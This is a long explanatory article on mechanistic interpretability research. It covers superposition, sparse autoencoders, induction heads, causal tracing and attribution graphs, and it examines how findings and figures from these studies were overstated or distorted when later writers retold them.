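The proof uses vectors whose entries are +1 or −1, chosen by coin flips and scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of *n* independent flips, each worth +1 or −1, so it is usually close to 0. The chance that it exceeds ε is at most exp(−nε²/2). If there are few enough pairs, these chances add up to less than 1, so at least one set of flips must produce vectors with no dot product above ε. This works for up to exp(nε²/4) vectors, even if the dot products must also stay above −ε.

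One can get more from the same inequality by choosing the vectors one at a time. Each choice rules out at most a share 2 exp(−nε²/2) of all the possible sign patterns, so at least

½ exp(nε²/2)

choices are possible before the patterns run out. With a tolerance of five degrees, every 606 extra dimensions multiply this number by ten. With a tolerance of one degree, it takes about 15,100 extra dimensions to do the same, and the guarantee does not overtake the plain axes until there are about 79,000.

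Sanderson and Sun conclude that multiplying a space's dimensions by ten multiplies the number of separate ideas it can store by far more than ten. This is right for GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions if the vectors only have to be within five degrees of perpendicular to each other. But if they have to be within one degree, going from 10 dimensions to 100 raises the maximum from 10 vectors to at most 103.

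### The viewer's replacement figures

After the correction, the lesson page lists four estimates by a viewer, Nick Yoder. One is only that the number of vectors grows very quickly at 85 degrees. The table compares the other three with the guarantee from choosing sign patterns one at a time. In the table, "85 degrees" means any angle from 85 to 95 degrees.

| Dimensions | Angles allowed | Yoder's estimate | Number guaranteed |
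|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 89–91° | Growth gets interesting only above this size | about 10¹⁶ |
| 12,288 | 85–95° | Well over 40 billion, likely more than 10¹⁷ | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 116,000 | 85–95° | Well over 10¹⁰⁰, likely over 10¹⁶⁰ | about 10¹⁹¹ |

Yoder's two counts are correct and even conservative. His threshold of 250,000 dimensions is harder to judge because "interesting" is undefined, but it seems too high if that many dimensions already hold ten thousand trillion vectors.

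Yoder's method may be less sound than his answers. Hacker News users discussed his article on the subject in *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, a thread started by lawrenceyan. One commenter objected that the article ignores the existing mathematics of *spherical codes*, which are sets of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between them. The same commenter suspected, from an ambiguous axis on a graph, that Yoder had measured two vectors in 30,000 dimensions and extrapolated to 10²⁰⁰ vectors. That would be a poor way to reach such a number. The figures on the lesson page still hold because a separate proof supports them.

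All of these figures count directions. The title of the Hacker News thread replaces directions with "concepts" that language models pack. That is a claim about trained networks, so it needs evidence from them.

### Where the claim and the correction went

The false range does not seem to have spread far. The only copy that is easy to find is in the study notes that preserve the program. They describe a process that nudges the vectors "towards being perpendicular between 89-91 degrees" and do not mention the mistake. Neither the notes nor the correction is dated, so the notes may predate the correction.

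Other retellings left out the numbers. *Understanding How Large Language Models Store Facts* (Onepagecode, 2024) follows the video closely, including its worked example, and repeats the true claim that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It doesn't mention 10,000 vectors or any angles, so it doesn't repeat the error.

Yoder's figures have circulated without the story behind them. *Mathematical Foundations of High-Dimensional Concept Representation in Language Models*, an aggregator's summary of what appears to be his article, reports that GPT-3 can represent billions of concepts in 12,288 dimensions. It mentions a collaboration with Sanderson but not the failed demonstration that led to it. It also names the author as lawrenceyan, the user who posted the link on Hacker News.

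A correction on the lesson page is also poorly placed to reach people who learned the claim from the video, since they have already seen the plot and have no particular reason to look up a written version. YouTube doesn't let creators replace the file at a video's existing address. They can cut out a passage, add a note, or upload a corrected version at a new address, but then old links still lead to the old video. The study notes link to 18 minutes and 45 seconds into the video, so anyone who follows the link goes straight to the passage and could easily overlook a note underneath.

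Even on the lesson page, a reader who skims may stop at "Amazing!" and miss the next paragraph. A more careful reader might check the claim by running the program from the study notes, but it would probably draw the same spike around 90 degrees, which the reader would take as confirmation.

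## From small artificial networks to claims about how many concepts a language model holds

Writers who say that language models use superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions, often cite *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The networks in that paper were very small and were trained on artificial data.

The researchers chose artificial data because nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to check a proposed list against.

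### Five features in two dimensions

The input to each network is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A number is 0 with a fixed probability, called the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the original list, h is the compressed version and x′ is the restored one. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stands for one feature, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss, which adds up

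Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all the examples and features. The importance Iᵢ is another number that the researchers choose.

Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to store five features. If all five are always present, it stores the two most important at right angles and leaves out the other three. Without ReLU, it leaves them out however rare the features are. With ReLU, it starts to store extra features as the features become rarer, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. When all five are equally important and each is present only 5 percent of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

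The effect of rarity is easiest to calculate for two equally important features in one dimension. Suppose the network gives them the directions +1 and −1. If only one feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the outputs before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the network restores the input exactly. Errors occur only when both features are present and partly cancel out. If each is present with probability *p*, the average loss is p²/3. If the network instead stores one feature and always outputs the average value of the other, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4. When both features are always present, the loss is 0.33 for sharing the dimension and 0.08 for dropping a feature. When each is present 5 percent of the time, the loss is 0.0008 for sharing and 0.016 for dropping, about nineteen times as much.

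The pentagon works similarly but less neatly. If one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours get outputs of 0.31 and the two farther features get −0.81. ReLU removes the negative outputs, and the network learns slightly negative offsets that reduce the positive ones.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network on 400 equally important features with only 30 dimensions. The features formed small groups, each with a few dimensions to itself. These groups were arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra or square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions). Elhage and colleagues thought this pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a quirk of their set-up.

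The basic result is reliable. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced parts of it, and the paper ends with their comments. Redwood's team also found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different when they replaced ReLU with other activation functions.

### What the toy models say about real ones

Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition itself to carry over, mainly because some neurons in their toy networks respond strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, like neurons researchers had already seen in language models. They call this resemblance "only suggestive", and they are much less sure about the geometry.

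"Toy Models of Superposition" makes a stronger claim in its introduction, which offers "a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in artificial neural networks". The same sentence limits the claim to "a relatively natural setup" and suggests that superposition "may" occur in practice, but a writer can easily quote only the first half. The paper also gives the king and queen equation with a plain equals sign, as an example of features that correspond to directions.

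In its online glossary, the AI company ZeroEntropy writes that "Toy Models of Superposition" showed a small autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores its input) packing "5-10× more features than dimensions". The paper states no such range. The most crowded arrangement it names, the square antiprism, has about 2.7 features per dimension. The ratio rises as features become sparser, so ZeroEntropy may have taken its range from a chart, but the range would then apply only at certain levels of sparsity. The glossary does keep the paper's caveats that the autoencoder was small and that the ratio depends on sparsity.

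ZeroEntropy also presents the experiment as a demonstration of the geometry, in which the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Guha similarly expects the number of concepts a network can represent to grow exponentially. But in the toy models, doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of features. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from a few measurements. If each feature is present with probability *p*, the number of features is at most

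C × m / (p ln(1/p))

where C is a constant that they do not work out. Adding features that are just as common as the old ones means that more are present at once, so the interference adds up. The limit is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions, although it rises steeply with sparsity. Making every feature five times rarer, from 5 percent to 1 percent, raises it about 3.3 times. A larger language model might use its extra dimensions for rarer and rarer features, in which case the total could grow faster, but the exponential formula from geometry doesn't say how fast.

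Course notes can leave out a different kind of qualification. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, the computer scientist David Bau (2024) describes the small networks and artificial data accurately, but he writes that Elhage and colleagues argue that the entanglement of features is "inevitable". They argue nearly the opposite. In their toy models, a penalty on the activations removes superposition at the expense of a higher loss, and they see the sharp transition between networks with and without superposition as a reason to hope that researchers could eliminate it from real models. Bau may mean that superposition is inevitable under the conditions he has just explained it requires, which are rare features and a function like ReLU. A student who remembers only the word "inevitable" would think there was no point in trying to build a model without superposition.

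### What a sparse autoencoder does

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, are more careful with the idea in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They call superposition a hypothesis and introduce their method, a sparse autoencoder, with the words "If one believes these hypotheses". They applied the autoencoder to the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

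A sparse autoencoder attempts the toy network's task in reverse. The toy network squeezes a long list of features into a few numbers, while the sparse autoencoder starts with a model's activations and tries to recover a long list of features. It approximates the activations *a* by a sum

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

in which c is a fixed starting point, each dᵢ is a direction and each fᵢ is a strength that is either zero or positive. The directions are the entries in a learned list, called the dictionary, and their number *k* is the dictionary size. Training minimises

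‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₖ‖dₖ‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The first part penalises inaccurate approximations. The second penalises active entries, so that most strengths are zero for any given token, and the researcher sets λ to decide how much this matters. In the Claude study, fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and the approximation accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The dictionary therefore left up to a third of the variance unexplained.

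The researcher must also choose the dictionary size before training, because it determines the shape of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes. They called an entry "dead" if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead entries (%) | Remaining entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35 | about 2.7 million |
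| 33,554,432 | 65 | about 12 million |

The three sizes are exact powers of two (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵). Programmers often choose such numbers, but Claude is very unlikely to contain exactly 2²⁵ concepts. Even the last column is not a precise count, because an entry for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably seem dead in a sample of ten million.

Dictionary size also influences which concepts appear. Templeton and colleagues looked for entries for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with *N* active entries was more likely than not to include a concept that came up at least about once in every *N* tokens of text. By this rule, finding an entry for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with about a billion active entries. A researcher can therefore report more features by training a larger autoencoder on the same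 model.

### How the sizes became a count of concepts

When Anthropic announced the study, it said it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet". An Anthropic information sheet refers to "many millions of features". TIME reported that the researchers "found millions of features inside Claude", and GZERO Media put the number at 10 million. That figure doesn't match any of the dictionary sizes, but it may be rounded from the 12 million entries that were not dead. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) is the most cautious of these accounts, saying that the researchers "mapped portions" of the model's "mind".

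The journalists did not exaggerate what Anthropic had told them. Much of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which Templeton and colleagues use both for a concept a model represents and for a dictionary entry. The dictionary has millions of active entries, so "millions of features" is true in the second sense. Applying the phrase to the concepts in Claude would require evidence that each entry corresponds to one concept and that Claude itself separates concepts the way the dictionary does.

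Templeton and colleagues provide some evidence for this, but only from samples. They took 100 random entries and 100 random neurons, and used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to explain each one and then predict when it would be active. The predictions were significantly better for the entries. They also examined far fewer entries closely. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When they set this entry to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses that direction, but the researchers chose the entries they studied closely because they were easy to interpret.

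"We don't have an estimate of how many features there are", Templeton and colleagues also write, and they wonder whether a complete list is even the right way to think about the problem. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of one. This is consistent with "millions" as a rough lower limit, provided that the entries really are separate features.

### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

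That proviso is doubtful. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder became two features in the next one and eleven in the largest. If all eleven count as separate concepts, the number of concepts in the model seems to increase with the size of the autoencoder.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this effect systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then approximated the activations better, the new entry had supplied missing information, and if the approximation got worse, the entry had duplicated information already in the dictionary.

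Entries that pointed in a direction unlike any in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity below 0.7, tended to help. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary were missing from the dictionary half its size, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Two dictionaries of the same size had 94 percent of their entries in common, so the difference came mostly from size rather than chance.

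Missing entries are a reason to make dictionaries larger, but no size tested stood out as the right one. The approximation kept improving up to 98,304 entries, by smaller and smaller amounts. Larger dictionaries also have the fault of combining features that smaller ones keep apart.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, such as "blue" and "square", can describe every coloured shape using two entries at a time. A dictionary with nine entries, such as "blue square", needs only one at a time. The training formula gives a lower penalty to the dictionary with nine entries. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both at full strength adds a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points along their sum gives exactly the same approximation with a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.4λ. With 20 colours and 20 shapes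 (also invented numbers), a dictionary could describe every coloured shape with either 40 entries or 400.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It approximated each direction with about four entries from a list of only 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein was split into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people, and less obvious ones such as words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts and asked to pick the original entry out of five, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts explain only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many entries must contain something that the parts leave out. The number 2,304 is also a setting, so it should not be reported as the number of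 basic concepts in GPT-2.

These experiments used two fairly small models, and all their dictionaries were smaller than Anthropic's. Within those limits, they are strong evidence against using dictionary size as a count of concepts. Leask and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders can be useful, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. In their tests on GPT-2, the best size for detecting a property such as a text's language or sentiment varied between datasets. When the task was to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse.

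Later authors have made this criticism sound firmer too. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, write that Leask and colleagues found "approximately one-third" of the features in a larger dictionary to be absent from a smaller one. For the pair with 657 missing entries, the share is 43 percent. Other pairs may come closer to a third, but the share depends on the two dictionaries' sizes and the threshold for calling an entry new, and Lin and Liu mention neither. They also write that the work shows the idea of recovering a model's true features "fails empirically". Leask and colleagues say that they "cast doubt" on the idea and are uncertain whether a single correct set of features exists.

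### The evidence for superposition in language models

Guha treats Anthropic's dictionaries as proof of superposition. Guha reasons that because Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from a model with far fewer dimensions, the features "must necessarily be arranged near-orthogonally". Guha therefore calls superposition "an observed property of trained models".

The argument has two gaps. First, an autoencoder with 34 million entries will produce 34 million directions for any model, because the researchers fixed that number in advance. Second, vectors that outnumber the dimensions don't have to be nearly perpendicular, as the failed demonstration with 10,000 vectors showed. Related entries in the Claude dictionaries point in similar directions. For instance, the entries around the Golden Gate Bridge include Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco.

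Guha's own measurements are more direct, but they are of tokens, not features. The language models Guha measured have vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 130,000 tokens but only 768 to 8,192 dimensions. In one group of models, most pairs of token vectors are close to perpendicular, which Guha considers consistent with superposition. In another group they are not, and the average cosine similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Even the first group is weak evidence that training produces superposition, because random vectors in so many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and Guha finds that training changes this only modestly.

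Templeton and colleagues checked whether the entries in their smallest dictionary copied individual neurons. For 82 percent of the entries they examined, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. This supports the view that models spread features over many neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues point out that a network can do that without superposition, by using perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

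Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. Templeton and colleagues infer that the model contains many more features than they found. They also caution that a model can identify something by combining features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City. In principle, 40 perpendicular features, each either present or absent, can distinguish about a trillion combinations without superposition. The number of things a model can identify is therefore a poor guide to how many directions it uses.

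The case for superposition in language models is indirect but still reasonably good. Small networks use it when features are rare, and many of the things people write about are rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Superposition would also explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things and why a long dictionary of directions is easier to interpret than the neurons. A conclusive test would need an independent way to tell which directions a model uses as separate features, and researchers don't have one.

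Without such a test, it isn't clear whether 12 million is too high or too low for Claude 3 Sonnet. The missing boroughs suggest that the dictionary is incomplete, but the Einstein entry suggests that dictionaries list some combinations as if they were new features.

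## Findings about language models that lost their limits in retelling

Some claims become too broad when retold, even though their source is sound. Researchers have used stated methods to study how real language models continue patterns and recall facts, and what they compute in response to single prompts. These cases are at the edge of the subject because their results were measured. Later writers correctly treated these results as measurements but left out which models, tasks or prompts they covered.

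### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and then A again, the head makes B more likely to come next. For example, if the text so far is "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", with each word as one token, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

1. In an early layer, another attention head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
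2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Mrs". This query matches the key of any position that comes right after an earlier "Mrs", which here means "Dursley".
3. The head copies "Dursley" to the final position, which raises its probability as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, because the head does not rely on memorised pairs. The mechanism normally takes at least two layers, since the induction head uses the output of the earlier head. It can also lead to mistakes, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as an example. Around the time the heads formed, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

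Olsson and colleagues studied how much of a model's *in-context learning* comes from these heads. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model solves another. Olsson and colleagues explained this meaning but used the term more broadly, to mean how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. They measured how much lower the model's average loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

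In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither until the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared as well.

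Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their evidence separately for each type of model. The simplest models in the study had no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
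| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The best causal evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from *ablation*, which means removing a head and measuring how much worse the model gets. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The paper had no ablations for its full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, and relied mainly on timing and a few examples, such as a head that copied random sequences and also helped to translate between English, French and German. The paper noted that the timing could have another explanation. Models might learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

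The abstract of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is suitably cautious, describing "preliminary and indirect evidence" for a hypothesis that induction heads "might" be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. But one of the paper's headings reads "Arguments that induction heads are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", and anyone who skims the headings will miss the "might".

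### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output represents the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. Adding this output to a model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt.

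In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. But heads that score highly as induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function vector heads, and vice versa. They therefore removed induction heads again while sparing the top 2 percent of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

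Yin and Steinhardt got different results when they used the measure from 2022. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank in larger models. Below 160 million parameters, removing either type did little more damage than removing random heads. That is hard to reconcile with the strong evidence from small models in 2022, although Yin and Steinhardt did not remove the heads that did both jobs. Their experiments are evidence against induction heads being the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large, fully trained models, but they do not refute the 2022 hypothesis, which was about something else.

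Induction heads may still matter during training. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked, these heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads only around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one.

In their introduction, they cite the 2022 work and keep its hedge, writing that researchers "hypothesized" induction heads to be the primary mechanism. Soon afterwards they cite Olsson and colleagues for the "prevailing view" that these heads are the key mechanism for *few-shot* learning, the meaning of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues had set aside. They also cite Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) for this view,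 although its title calls the heads only "an" essential mechanism, and only for pattern matching.

Yin and Steinhardt also write that the initial evidence came from small models with one to three layers and no MLPs. But Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, including much larger ones, though their ablations covered only the smaller models. Yin and Steinhardt therefore describe the 2022 claim as broader than it was and the evidence for it as narrower. Their experiments don't depend on either description, and they explain the two meanings of in-context learning clearly elsewhere in the paper.

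Writers can also avoid this problem by citing a paper for a weaker claim. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) cites Olsson and colleagues only to say that some components "implement specific algorithmic behaviors", with induction heads as an example. The existence of such components is well established, so the claim needs no hedge.

On some tasks, induction heads do seem essential. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to learn to predict artificial token sequences. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Sequences like these may suit a mechanism that continues patterns,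 and removing *all* the induction heads would also remove any that work as function vector heads. A statement that induction heads "drive in-context learning" is therefore incomplete without the task and the measure.

### Where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the activations from the first run. The effect of those activations is

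P(Seattle, with noise and the activations restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If the difference is large, the restored activations carried information that the model needed for its answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points at the same token, and attention only 1.6. These are averages, so they do not show that every fact passes through layer 15.

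Causal tracing concerns activations, which change with every prompt. A fact that the model remembers must be in the parameters, so Meng and colleagues also tried to change a fact by changing parameters. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix W in one MLP as a memory. When the input is a key *k* that stands for the subject, the matrix returns a value Wk that helps to produce the answer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and replaces W with

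W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the subject now leads to the new answer. The matrix C summarises keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and ROME uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

Meng and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the subject's last token. They conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well, so they weren't claiming that each fact has its own layer.

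### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, one would expect edits to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. They scored success as

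(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both are probabilities of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

ROME scored 0.99 on average at layer 6, its default, and above 0.96 at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing did not predict which edits would work best. At layer 6 the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

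These percentages need some care because ROME worked almost perfectly at nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the layer's effect probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance. That left far more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset.

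Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that tracing is useless, because it shows where activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. Tracing also helped identify the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better on average at that token. They note that they used only short English prompts and two models, so the result may not hold for larger models.

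### How later texts use causal tracing

The abstract of the 2022 paper says that the results confirm "an important role" for MLPs in the middle layers. In a Synced news article, Hecate He (2022) wrote that the work "pinpoints the crucial role" of these MLPs. "Pinpoints" makes the location sound more exact, but Meng and colleagues also use the words "decisive" and "essential" in the paper, so the article's claim is only a little stronger than theirs.

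Some papers omit a more important limit when they use tracing to decide where to edit. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024), published a year after Hase and colleagues' paper, uses tracing results to choose the fifth MLP layer. It also cites successful edits at a traced location as evidence that the model stores the association there. But an edit that works in one layer is weak evidence of where the association is stored if edits in most other layers work too.

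*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applies tracing to a two-layer toy model and cites the first MLP's higher score as the reason for editing that layer. It may well be a good layer to edit, but the tracing score does not establish that. The paper also checked whether the tracing result carried over to its toy model, which is more careful than assuming it did.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) keeps the limit on what causal tracing shows. It uses the tracing of a fact about Paris as an example of an incomplete explanation, because researchers can find one part of a model that contributes to an answer without finding all the others.

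### The Michael Jordan example

Sanderson and Sun take up the same question in the lesson that contains the faulty vector demonstration. They invent a mechanism by which an MLP could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. They first state two assumptions, that the model has nearly perpendicular directions for the first name "Michael", the last name "Jordan" and basketball, and that an earlier attention step has combined both names in one vector E.

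If M and J are the directions for the two names, the first step for one neuron is to compute

(M + J) · E − 1

The dot product is 2 for Michael Jordan, so the result is 1. For Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, the result is at most 0 because only one name matches. ReLU removes any negative result, so the neuron is active only for the full name. An active neuron adds the basketball direction to the vector, which the model can use to predict the next word.

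This is a good illustrative result because it shows that simple arithmetic can store a fact, without suggesting that anyone found this neuron in a model. Later in the lesson, Sanderson and Sun say that single neurons in real models "very rarely" represent one clean feature like Michael Jordan. This caveat comes after the worked example and a long count of GPT-3's parameters, so a viewer who stops early would miss it, but the lesson uses the word "suppose" from the start.

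The lesson also mentions December 2023 research by a team at Google DeepMind. Sanderson and Sun report its "very general high-level conclusion" that facts seem to be stored in MLPs, and add that the mechanism was still not fully understood. Their summary is fair, but it omits that the evidence concerned only one kind of fact.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. One follow-up post from Google DeepMind calls this a "narrow task", and another explains how the team narrowed recall for athletes with two-token names down to five MLP layers. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the name, and after the five MLP layers a linear classifier can read off the sport.

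The team did not find out how the five layers do this, and could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. They tested and rejected the idea that the model combines the names in one step, which is essentially what the invented Michael Jordan neuron does. After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person, they had mostly given up on reverse-engineering the lookup. They acknowledged that 1,500 facts were few for studying five layers with about 10,000 neurons each, since many different explanations could fit so little data.

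Nanda and colleagues expect other facts about named people and things to work in a similar way, but they call this an extrapolation, supported by earlier research. Their work is good evidence that early MLPs in one model look up athletes' sports, but weaker evidence about facts in general. It is not evidence for the neuron in the lesson, and Sanderson and Sun never said it was.

### The quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight

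In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for following a model's steps on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first built a replacement for the model's MLPs from 30 million features that people can often interpret. They then drew an *attribution graph* for each prompt, showing how the active features influence one another and the answer.

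Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". The graph describes a replacement model, so they checked it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step one.

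"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports near its beginning that its attribution graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though this is "difficult to quantify precisely". The researchers chose the prompts themselves, and they do not say there how many they tried or what made an insight satisfying. The quarter is an informal estimate by experienced users of the method. The researchers add that the examples in the paper are successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

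Knowledge Atlas, a personal website of study notes, restates the estimate as a "~25% graph hit-rate". The notes keep the phrase "satisfying insight" but drop the warning about precision and the words "we've tried". The term "hit-rate" suggests that someone defined a hit and counted the hits, and a reader might expect the same rate on other prompts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to sort the features in attribution graphs into groups, which people normally do by hand. On two-step questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas, their program found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This does not mean that the method has improved from 25 to 97 percent, because the 97 is a count of how often a program found one expected group on one type of question, while the quarter is a judgement about how much people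 learned from a varied set of prompts.

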